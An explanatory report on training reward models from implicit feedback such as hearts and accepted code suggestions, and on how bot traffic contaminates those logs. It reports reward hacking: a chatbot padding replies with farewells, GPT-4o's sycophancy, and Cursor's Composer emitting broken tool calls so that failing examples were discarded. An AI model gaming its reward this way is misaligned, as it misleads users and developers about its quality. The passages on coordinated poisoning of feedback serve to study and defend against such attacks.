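# Learning human preferences from clicks, dwell time and reactions when some of them come from bots

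## How systems learn preferences from behaviour

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records during normal use and its developers treat as a sign of preference, such as a click on a search result, time spent on a page or a copied answer. Search engines and recommenders have learned from it for more than two decades, and companies that build chat assistants and code editors now do the same. They collect copies, emoji reactions and accepted suggestions, fit a model that predicts them, and train a language model to produce more of the kind of output that received them.

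Some of the recorded behaviour comes from software. Crawlers follow links, fraud scripts click on advertisements, and AI agents browse for users who never see the page. The log stores these actions in the same format as human actions, so a developer who trains on it may reward a language model for output that no person liked.

The alternative is explicit feedback, where people are asked for their preferences. A rating asks a person to put one answer on a scale; a pairwise comparison shows two answers and asks which is better. Most assistants learned how to behave from explicit feedback, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare answers and a model trained on their choices guides further training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain that explicit feedback gives definite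 positives and negatives but interrupts users and costs money, while implicit feedback is cheap and plentiful but contains no definite negatives. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, base their work at Meta on another concern, that annotators follow guidelines researchers wrote and everyday users may care about other things.

A heart or a thumbs-up is somewhere between a click and a survey answer. People press it deliberately, but nobody asks them to, and most never do. Statistically it behaves much more like a click, and Han and colleagues class it as implicit feedback. The most important similarity here is that anyone with access to the product, including a bot, can add clicks or reactions to the log, whereas a company knows who its annotators are.

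### From a log to a trained model

In its study, Meta trained a model on logs of real conversations with the Meta AI chatbot, then ran the model on real traffic. Users of the chatbot can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave them as they end a conversation.

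Han and colleagues labelled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and attached up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Only one response in a thousand had a heart, so a classifier could score 99.9% accuracy by always predicting "no heart". They therefore sampled responses with hearts more heavily, producing a set of one million examples, 10% of them with hearts.

The third step is the reward model, a model trained on feedback to score outputs. Meta's version, P[Love], is a small Llama 3 language model (8 billion parameters) with its usual output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. For a conversation x and response y, call that number u(x, y). The function σ squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy, where s is the label:

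loss = −[ s · log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ]

This loss is smallest on average when the predicted probability of a heart equals the share of hearts among similar records in the training set. The formula does not depend on who pressed the heart.

Pairwise comparisons call for a different loss. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired contests, gives each response a score r and sets the probability that response a beats response b at σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). Training then minimises

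loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

In a pairwise comparison, both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt's effect on the two scores cancels out. A classifier trained on reactions to single responses has to separate the effect of the subject from the quality of the answer, because a chat about loneliness attracts more hearts than one about tax forms, whatever the assistant writes.

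Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by training on single labelled responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired comparisons, removed one response at random from each pair, labelled the remaining one "accepted" or "rejected", and trained a model with cross-entropy. It was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. That is encouraging, but every label in the test came from somebody who had compared two answers. A production log, where 999 messages in 1,000 carry no reaction, is a harder case.

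Before using P[Love] for training, the team checked it in two ways. On 5,000 later conversations it reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that a message with a heart outscored one without in 85% of random pairings. They also scored the answers of ten earlier chat models to 10,000 fixed prompts and compared each model's average with the change in the rate of hearts when it went live. The correlation was 0.95. Han and colleagues conclude that the score can help to block a bad release before users see it. But ten models is a small sample, and nobody had trained them to collect hearts. The check also compares predicted hearts with logged hearts, so if bots gave hearts in the training log and continued to do so during the live tests, the predicted and logged rates would still move together and the correlation would be just as high.

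The team's evidence that heart reactions indicate anything beyond the reaction itself comes from a regression on retention. Users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. However, P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the team judged it likely to be useful only for tone and style.

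The last step trains a chat model against the score. In general form, the developer adjusts the model π to maximise

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the second term measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of a reference version, and β sets the price of drifting. Meta started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, generated four candidate answers per prompt, and updated the model towards the best-scoring one. Two further reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Only the weight on hearts varied. Users then met one of three versions at random in an A/B test, a live comparison with at least a million prompts per version.

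| Weight on P[Love] | Live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Heart reactions increased, but helpfulness fell by about 4% at the moderate weight and 16% at the aggressive one. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

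At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, so the 9.7% gain is roughly 97 extra hearts and the 28% gain roughly 280. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from just under 1% to nearly 19%, assuming the prompts are independent. A few busy automated accounts in one arm of the test could produce a difference of 97 hearts without any change in what people liked.

The "bye" column shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. This can happen even when the log contains only honest human reactions. People tend to leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. Training amplified the association. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes answered gibberish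 with repeated farewells.

In Han and colleagues' study, P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely reward an assistant for saying no. The team tried to filter out such records with a light safety classifier, but saw only marginal improvement and gave up on major filtering. They kept the adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the separate safety reward to offset them. "Adversarial" here refers to people who dislike refusals; the study does not discuss bots. The reasoning does not transfer well to bots, because a safety reward can offset a preference for unsafe answers, but there is no second reward to offset automated accounts' preference for a harmless phrase or a particular brand of headphones.

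### Other products that learn from reactions and acceptances

In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and to user feedback that probably amplified the shift. The A/B tests had looked good, as would be expected when the test metrics include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

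A second Meta team was more sceptical of reactions than the first. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers for five signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user replied within ten minutes, but decided against using any of them as a direct target for reinforcement learning. One reason was that the ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a classifier could predict the label by recognising the use and ignoring the quality. This is the prompt effect that the cross-entropy loss leaves uncancelled, here in a production system. The classifiers also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. The team used annotators' comparisons as the main reward, and used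 two of the classifiers, for replies and thumbs-up, only to help rank candidate answers when assembling training data.

Code assistants have the most direct version of the signal, since a programmer either accepts a suggestion or does not. The code editor Cursor proposes the next edit as the user types, and the user takes it by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on the outcome, with no reward model in between. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

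0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The model therefore learns to stay quiet when acceptance is less likely than that. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The model it released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

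Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can ship a new version as often as every five hours. It also describes two loopholes that Composer found. The pipeline discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because unwritten code drew no penalty. The team argues that live training exposes such tricks sooner than a simulation would, since real users with work to do are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, optimising it leads to a better model by definition. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and both loopholes came from the reward rule. It also assumes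 that the users are people.

A system's designers have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a small open version of this kind of training, in which a suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes some other edit. A good suggestion is therefore labelled as rejected if a programmer spends eleven seconds reading it.

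Some companies log acceptances but don't train on them directly. GitHub used a large language model as the grader when refining the Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and used live acceptance and hide rates to decide which version to ship. Nearly thirty candidates failed that test over one summer before a November release passed, with acceptance up 26.5%. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the same approach for the successor model. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, report a similar arrangement at the toolmaker JetBrains, where a language model scored the preference pairs and acceptance rates were used to evaluate the deployed product. This keeps automated acceptances out of the reward, but they can still affect which model ships, because choosing one candidate in thirty by its logged acceptance rate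 also optimises for that rate. GitHub has since announced that, from 24 April 2026, it may train its models on data that includes outputs users accepted or modified and their thumbs ratings, unless they opt out. Business and enterprise accounts are exempt.

Systems can also learn preferences from users' ordinary replies. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method compares the probability the model gives each word of its original answer with and without the complaint in its context, and discourages the words that the complaint makes less likely.

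### Position bias, missing feedback and contamination

Three separate faults stand between a log like these and the preferences of the people behind it.

Position bias comes from the layout. In a position-based click model, a user clicks an item only if they look at its rank and find it appealing.

P(click at rank k) = P(user looks at rank k) × P(item appeals)

Suppose 90% of users look at the first result and 10% look at the eighth. A first result that appeals to one person in five gets clicks from 18% of users, while an eighth result that appeals to three in five gets clicks from 6%. Ranking by raw clicks would therefore put the less appealing result ahead. A chat assistant usually shows one answer at a time, but a message's place in the conversation has a comparable effect. Nie and colleagues found that users skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the concrete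 answer that follows, which taught their model of thumbs-up feedback to prefer long answers over useful questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common.

Missing feedback is a problem of silence. Wang and colleagues write an observed copy as a product:

Y = Y* × T

Here Y* is 1 if the user liked the response, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act when they like a response. A copy appears in the log only when both are 1. A zero can mean that the user disliked the response, or that they liked it but had no reason to copy it. The mix varies by task, because people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat. Meta's labelling treats all the messages without hearts, 99.9% of the log, as negatives.

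A log produced entirely by people would still have both of these faults. Propensity methods are designed to correct them by estimating how likely a user was to see an item or act on it.

Contamination is the presence of records that no person produced. In Wang and colleagues' equation a zero is ambiguous but a one is certain, because a copy implies a liking. An automated copy breaks that half of the equation as well. The usual way to write this is as a mixture:

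P_observed = (1 − ε) P_human + ε P_bot

P_human is the distribution of records that people produce, including position bias and silence, and P_bot is the distribution that automated agents produce. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of records that come from automated agents, and its value depends heavily on what counts as a record. For example, if automated accounts receive 1% of a million chatbot messages and leave hearts on 5% of those, while people leave hearts at Meta's rate of 0.1%, then people contribute 990 hearts and automated accounts contribute 500. The contamination fraction is 1% of messages, but the label share, which is the automated share of positive labels, is about 34%. If the developer then raises positives to 10% of the training set, as Meta did, automated accounts produce about 4% of all training examples.

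The log alone gives only the left-hand side of the equation. In this example, the observed rate of heart reactions is 0.149%, and it would be the same if there were no bots and users gave hearts slightly more often.

Cursor's simplified rule shows how ε affects a model's behaviour. If software accepts a tenth of all suggestions whatever their quality, a suggestion that people would accept with probability p will appear to be accepted at a rate of 0.9p + 0.1. This rate passes the 25% threshold once p reaches about 17%, so the model starts showing programmers suggestions they would accept only one time in six.

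### Kinds of automated agent

P_bot lumps together programs that have little in common apart from not being people.

Crawlers fetch pages to index them, copy them or check that they work. Many request a page without triggering the script that records clicks, so they inflate view counts but not click counts. Others run a full browser and follow every link. Their clicks don't reflect quality, but they aren't uniform either, since a crawler visits whatever its rules put first. Crawlers seldom have accounts or leave reactions such as hearts.

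Click-fraud scripts click on advertisements to earn revenue for the site that hosts them or to drain a competitor's advertising budget. The damage to the reward model is a by-product. Operators have a strong incentive to make their scripts pass for human, because advertising networks refuse to pay for obvious bots. The scripts may therefore scroll, pause and vary their timing, which makes dwell time as doubtful a signal as clicks.

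An operator of coordinated accounts can deliberately try to change what a system learns. The operator runs many accounts, or hires people to run them, and uses them to like, upvote or copy the outputs the operator wants the system to favour. This is targeted poisoning. Unlike in the other cases, the operator chooses P_bot and can adjust it after watching what the system learns. Hired people blur the definition of a bot, because a person presses the button but is following an instruction rather than expressing a preference.

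Delegated agents, which are software acting on a particular person's instructions, are the hardest to classify. For example, an AI agent asked to find a cheap hotel in Lisbon may open forty listings and book one. The booking probably gives some information about what the person wants, but the forty clicks mostly reflect how the agent searches. It may read every result on the page when a person would look at three, and it may choose by the wording of a description when a person would go by the photographs. Whether such records count as contamination depends on whose preferences the reward model is supposed to capture and which action the log recorded. Deleting them all discards some real human choices, while keeping them all trains one AI system on another's habits as if they were users' preferences.

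## Measuring how much of the feedback is automated

Published estimates of how much online activity is automated range from under 1% to over 60%, in large part because researchers and companies counted different things. Nearly all of them counted some form of web traffic (page requests, visits or search users). A reward model learns from actions such as hearts, copies and accepted suggestions, and the automated share of those may be far larger or smaller.

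### Traffic measurements, old and new

Search engines had this problem first. Aggressive search bots are easy to spot, so *SBotMiner* (Yu, Xie and Ke, 2010) targets bots that send queries at a low rate and spread them across many sources. It looks for coordinated groups instead of judging each user alone. In logs sampled from two months, it found more than 123 million bot pageviews, or 3.8% of the total. This figure is best read as a minimum, because the method could miss a low-rate bot that acted alone.

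Duskin and Feitelson, in *Distinguishing Humans from Bots in Web Search Logs*, counted users and got a much lower number. They used a public AOL log from 2006, with 36 million entries from over 650,000 users across three months. The log doesn't label bots. For each measure of behaviour, such as queries per day, they set two thresholds and classed users below the lower one as human and users above the upper one as bots, leaving the rest unclassified. Combining the measures, they classed 92.39% of users as human and 0.58% as probable bots, with 7.03% undecided. Even if all of these labels are correct, the true share of bots could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7.6%. The share flagged as bots also depended heavily on the measure. Queries per minute alone flagged 0.40% of users, while time spent searching without a break flagged 5.03%.

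A small share of users can produce a large share of activity. Duskin and Feitelson mention a source in a 2002 AltaVista log that would count as one user but sent 22,580 queries, 16,502 of them for "britney spears". A bot can also search at a human pace and still click the same company's link every time, so it can distort a reward model even if, as they argue, a bot good enough to pass for human does no harm in a study of typical human searching.

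Current figures come mostly from companies that sell bot protection or data about bots, and so benefit from large numbers. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large part of the web, sells site owners tools to block bots or charge them for access. It reported in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites is now automated. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, gives 35.5%. The lower figure covers all requests, including those for images and scripts, while the higher one is in line with Cloudflare's count of requests for HTML pages alone, which the technology news site The Stack reported as 60.5% in August 2026.

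Four other companies publish their own figures. DataDome's come from the sites it protects, but about 60% of its customers use another service that removes some bots first, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives a much higher share, based on the applications it defends. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports a count by the data company 51Degrees that covers only AI companies' bots and excludes Google's main crawler. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* covers sites that use the company's analytics.

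| Figures from | Automated share | Share of what | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, via TechnologyChecker | 35.5% (July–September 2026) | all web requests | bot control, paid access |
| Cloudflare, via The Stack | 60.5% (August 2026) | requests for HTML pages | bot control, paid access |
| DataDome, via Rijo | 26.5% (July 2025–June 2026) | requests to customers' sites | bot protection |
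| Imperva | over 53% (2025) | traffic to defended applications | bot protection |
| Known Agents | 35% (mid-2026) | visits to over 5,000 sites | analytics of bot visits |
| 51Degrees, via Benjamin | 13% (year to May 2026) | sessions, AI companies' bots only | web data |

In June 2026, bots made about 57% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network but 35% of all requests. The shares probably differ because a person's browser also requests a page's images and scripts, which a crawler often skips. Both figures can be right if people's browsers make roughly two and a half times as many requests per page as bots do. The Stack described the summer of 2026 as the first time bots had overtaken people on Cloudflare's network, but PPC Land's report on Cloudflare's 2025 review shows that people already made only 43.5% of HTML requests.

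### Why crawler traffic is a poor guide to feedback

Very little automated traffic leaves feedback, because most of it comes from crawlers, which seldom have accounts. On Known Agents' list of the busiest types of bot, crawlers for search engines and search-marketing tools together make up 42.5%, while AI agents that operate a browser don't appear.

AI traffic is mostly bulk collection too. HUMAN Security, which sells bot defence, classifies only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025 as agents and the rest as crawlers and scrapers (*The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report*, 2026). Later numbers from DataDome are similar. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports nearly 25 billion AI requests on DataDome's network in the third quarter of 2026. Browsers operated by AI agents made 58.2 million requests in September, under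 1% of the quarter's monthly average for all AI requests.

The agents that do behave like users mostly browse. HUMAN Security found 77% of their activity on product and search pages and 2.3% at checkout. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that AI agents placed about one in 6,150 orders, or 0.016%, on Black Friday 2026. A recommender that learns from product views is therefore much more exposed to shopping agents than one that learns from purchases. The small share of orders doesn't show that bots leave few reactions such as hearts, because reactions are free and orders cost money.

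Traffic figures can also miss the bots that affect the feedback. Someone who uses a few hundred accounts to leave 1,000 hearts on a chatbot's messages adds perhaps a few thousand requests to a service that handles billions.

### From traffic share to label share

The missing quantity is how often bots react. Suppose a log holds N messages and a fraction ε of them went to automated accounts. If bots leave a heart on a fraction b of their messages and people on a fraction h of theirs, bots leave εbN hearts and people leave (1 − ε)hN. The N cancels, and the bots' share of positive labels is

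label share = εb / (εb + (1 − ε)h)

If bots in the earlier example (h = 0.1%, ε = 1%) react to 10% of the messages they receive instead of 5%, then out of a million messages, bots leave 1,000 hearts and people leave 990. Bots supply just over half of the positive labels, although they receive only 1% of the messages.

The ratio of bot hearts to human hearts is easier to reason with:

bot hearts / human hearts = ε / (1 − ε) × b / h

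If bots react as often as people, b/h is 1 and the label share equals ε. Search clicks may be close to this case. Duskin and Feitelson found that probable bots clicked on results, some rarely and some often. They also cite work by Kang and colleagues in which the click distributions of bots and humans were indistinguishable. If bots never react, they supply no positive labels, however much traffic they generate. The table gives the label share for several values of b and ε, with people's reaction rate fixed at 0.1%.

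| Bots' reaction rate (b) | ε = 0.1% of messages | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 50% | 92% |

Bots can distort rare reactions the most. If people react to one message in a thousand, a bot that reacts to every message does so a thousand times as often. In a code editor whose users accept 30% of suggestions, a bot that accepts everything does so only 3.3 times as often as they do, so bots that receive 1% of the suggestions produce about 3.3% of the acceptances.

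Developers who train on rare reactions usually upsample them, as Meta did. This leaves the label share unchanged. If a developer samples positive records k times as heavily as negative ones, bot hearts and human hearts both gain a factor of k, which cancels:

kεb / (kεb + k(1 − ε)h) = εb / (εb + (1 − ε)h)

However, upsampling raises the automated hearts' share of the whole training set. In the worked example, they go from 0.1% of all messages to 5% of all examples if positives make up a tenth of the set. The cancellation also assumes that the developer draws positives at random. Keeping at most one heart per account, for example, would lower the label share if bots leave more hearts per account than people do.

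### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A developer rarely knows ε or b. It can instead run a bot detector over the records and count the flags. Detectors work from signals such as timing and network address, and they make mistakes in both directions. Sensitivity is the share of automated records that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human records that it flags. The overall flag rate combines the two:

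flag rate = sensitivity × automated share + false-positive rate × (1 − automated share)

Solving for the automated share gives

automated share = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes errors. Suppose a developer's detector flags 6% of records and has a false-positive rate of 2%. The automated share is 0.04 / 0.68, or 5.9%, if the detector's sensitivity is 70%, but 0.04 / 0.28, or 14.3%, if its sensitivity is 30%.

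The first estimate is close to the raw flag rate only because the number of bots the detector misses happens to be about the same as the number of people it wrongly flags. About three in ten of the flagged records come from people.

More data won't determine which estimate is right. With a million independent records, random error in the 5.9% estimate is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but uncertainty about sensitivity changes the estimate by more than eight points.

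When bots are rare, an error in the detector's false-positive rate distorts the estimate more than an equal error in its sensitivity. Suppose the detector flags 2.5% of records and has a sensitivity of 70%. Lowering the assumed false-positive rate from 2% to 1% raises the estimated automated share from 0.7% to 2.2%. A developer can check this rate by running the detector on the activity of people it has verified. If the detector flags a smaller share of the log than the assumed false-positive rate, the formula returns a negative share, which usually means that the rate was measured on people unlike the product's ordinary users.

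The formula works for any set of records, provided that the sensitivity and false-positive rate describe the same set. It estimates ε when applied to all messages. If the developer applies it only to messages with hearts, it estimates the label share directly, which removes the need to guess b but requires knowing the detector's sensitivity to bots that leave hearts. A detector that performs well on crawlers may do much worse on accounts built to look like fans.

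### Finding out how many bots a detector misses

Sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires some records that are known to be automated. Duskin and Feitelson describe how Kang and colleagues got such records on a search engine. They showed CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, to a small subset of users, treated the results as correct labels, and trained a classifier on them. If the developer picks users at random, the sample contains each type of bot in proportion to its presence in the log, which no other method here achieves. The labels are less trustworthy than they used to be because AI models can now solve many of these puzzles, and a person can solve one for an agent.

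A decoy is something that only software should touch, such as a link that is in a page's code but invisible on the screen. A chat product could similarly look for heart reactions to messages shown without a heart button. The developer then checks how many of the accounts caught this way are also flagged by the ordinary detector. If 2,000 accounts touch a decoy and the detector flags 1,400 of them without using the decoy data, its estimated sensitivity is 70%. This is probably too high for the log as a whole, since a program crude enough to follow an invisible link is likely to be easy to catch in other ways. The link doesn't appear in screenshots, so the decoy misses AI agents that work from them. Decoys can also catch people, because screen-reading software may read a hidden link aloud to a blind user unless the page hides it from that software too.

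Counting decoy hits is not enough to estimate a detection tool's sensitivity, because that also requires the number of bots the tool missed. For example, WebDecoy, which sells invisible links and other detection tools, recorded only the crawlers it caught on its own site in November 2026, with 29,322 detections of AI crawlers and 14,813 of search-engine crawlers (*AI Crawler Report*, 2026).

With seeded test bots, the developer runs its own bots against the product, so it knows how many there are. It tags their records to keep them out of training and counts how many the detector flags. This doesn't take many test sessions. If the detector flags 140 of 200 independent sessions, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 64% to 76%. In the earlier example, with 6% flagged and 2% false positives, the automated share is then between 5.4% and 6.5%. If the detector flags only 60 of the 200,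 the range is much wider, from 11.6% to 18.5%.

In June 2026 DataDome did something similar from the outside, sending ten test bots to the home pages of 21,491 popular websites. Rijo reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through and about one in forty stopped them all. The test measures only blocking, and a site may recognise a bot, let it in and leave its clicks out of the training data. DataDome also designed the bots and sells bot protection. Still, the result suggests that many sites have no effective way to keep simple bots out of their logs.

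The main weakness of seeded bots is that they may not resemble the real ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of simple scripts and 10% of AI agents that use an ordinary browser. A developer who tests it only with scripts will measure a sensitivity of 90% and estimate, from the same 6% flag rate, that 4.5% of records are automated. If three-quarters of the bots in the log are AI agents, the true sensitivity is 30% and the automated share is 14.3%. Seeded bots also have to arrive by the same routes as real ones. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* that requests sent directly to an API or mobile endpoint may never run the browser code that some detection relies on.

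Some agents identify themselves, so a developer can use their records as a ready-made test set. The developer removes the declared name from each record, runs the detector on what is left, and counts how many records it flags. HUMAN Security found that many requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. These false names do little harm to the test, because a script posing as ChatGPT's crawler is still automated. Selection is a bigger problem, because named bots are mostly crawlers and page fetchers. The test misses agents that browse through a regular browser, since they don't use those names.

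Testing a bot detector on a well-known agent can overstate how well it works. Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent, uses a browser in a cloud data centre, and in DataDome's sample 99.3% of its requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A detector that checks network addresses would catch nearly all of these requests but could still miss an agent running on someone's laptop. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how servers can observe an intermediary but not the user behind it, and proposes a shared way to identify such traffic. If operators adopt it, developers will get a better sample of agents acting for users, but only of those whose operators cooperate.

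### When sensitivity drifts

A sensitivity estimate goes out of date when the detector changes. Cloudflare's measured bot share averaged 35.2% from 1 to 23 September 2026 and 39.6% over the following week. TechnologyChecker found that the share jumped on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and attributes the jump to a change in what Cloudflare classified as automated. This is the most plausible explanation, since bot traffic in unrelated countries seldom changes overnight. If the false-positive rate stayed at 2% and the true share of bots did not change, a modest rise in sensitivity, from 70% to 79%, would account for the whole increase.

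An unchanged detector's sensitivity also drifts as bots change. On DataDome's network, requests from AI-operated browsers rose from 12.5 million in August 2026 to 58.2 million in September. Muse accounted for a third of the September total, although it became fully available only on the 22nd. A developer who measured sensitivity in August would have tested against a different mix of agents than in September. Operators who want their accounts to pass as human will also adjust the accounts once they notice a detector catching them.

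A developer can tell whether the detector or the bots have changed by running two sets of test bots every month, one fixed and one updated to match current agents. If the detector's flag rate on the fixed set moves, the detector has changed. If that rate holds steady but the rate on the updated set falls, newer agents are evading the detector, and applying the old sensitivity to the log will understate the automated share.

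## What automated feedback does to a learned reward

The damage bots do to a reward model depends on how they choose as well as how many labels they supply. Random choices weaken the preferences the model learns but usually leave them in the right order. If the bots favor the same options, they can reverse that order, sometimes with only a few percent of the labels.

### Bots that choose at random

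Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and bots make a fraction ε of the comparisons by tossing a coin. In the log, A wins with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε/2

Flipping labels, which means swapping the preferred and rejected options in a record, has the same effect. If the data contains only human comparisons and a random fraction f of them is flipped, A wins with probability (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), which equals p′ when f = ε/2. The flip rate is half the bots' share, ε, because a bot that chooses at random agrees with a person half the time.

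If people prefer response A to response B with probability p = 0.8, and a fraction ε = 0.2 of the logged choices come from bots that pick at random, then A is chosen with probability p′ = 0.74 in the log. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two responses' scores is log(p / (1 − p)), so the bots reduce it from 1.39 to 1.05. A still scores higher as long as some of the choices come from people, because p′ − ½ = (1 − ε)(p − ½).

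Strong preferences lose the largest share of their margin. With the same 20% of bots choosing at random, a response that people prefer 60% of the time loses a fifth of its margin, while one that they prefer 99% of the time loses more than half, falling from 4.60 to 2.11. Even if people were unanimous, the bots would pick the wrong response in a tenth of all comparisons, which caps the margin at 2.20. A reward model trained on this log could learn that a dangerous answer is only moderately worse than a safe one. The developer also needs about 1/(1 − ε)² times as many comparisons to confirm a weak preference, or 56% more in this case.

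Random hearts on single messages have a similar effect. Suppose people leave hearts on 0.12% of the messages they receive in style A and 0.08% in style B. Bots receive 1% of the messages in each style and leave hearts on 5% of those, whatever they contain. The logged rates are then 0.169% and 0.129%. Style A is still ahead, but its log-odds advantage is a third smaller because bots supply about a third of the hearts.

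Even bots that favor neither style can reverse this order if they don't see both styles equally often. If the automated accounts received only style B, its rate would still be 0.129%, but style A's would be 0.12%, putting style B ahead. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because each bot sees both responses. If the product also shuffles their positions, a bot that always picks the left-hand response in effect chooses between them at random.

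### How much random noise reward models tolerate

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data, which has about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the result, an 86-million-parameter DeBERTa and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. According to a fitted curve, the average margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Bots that choose at random would flip only half the labels they give, so they would have to make about 33% and 65% of the comparisons to halve the margin.

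By the formula for p′, a 25% flip rate halves the margin of a weak preference, and a lower rate halves the margin of a strong one. DeBERTa's 16.3% is consistent with this. Gemma's 32.6% is higher than a perfectly fitted model could reach, so part of it must come from the training run or the curve. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models with different architectures and training settings are weak evidence for that.

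Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, barely reflected the damage. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, and fell to chance only at 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much, and random flips tend to preserve that order. It also hides changes that offset each other. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently than it did when trained on clean labels. Given the 0.9-point loss, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

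As the labels became noisier, the scores tracked answer length more closely. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. At 50% it dropped back to 0.15, but the rank correlation was 0.39. Wu's summary describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, which mixes the two measures. Labels flipped half the time have no connection with length, so the ordering must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the model's earlier training. Random bots may therefore shrink a reward model's scores and also make them depend more on superficial features, because the preference signal is weaker.

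Two other experiments seem to show greater tolerance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used ordinal feedback, in which annotators grade each pair on a seven-point scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They replaced some grades with random ones and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the result. On RewardBench, a public set of pairs with known better answers, the average score fell from 84.3% with clean grades to 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three-quarters. They describe the result at 25% as matching the clean baseline, which is true of their second benchmark but not of RewardBench. Some of the four-point fall on RewardBench may be chance, because the score also ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, with no steady trend, when they instead moved grades by a single step.

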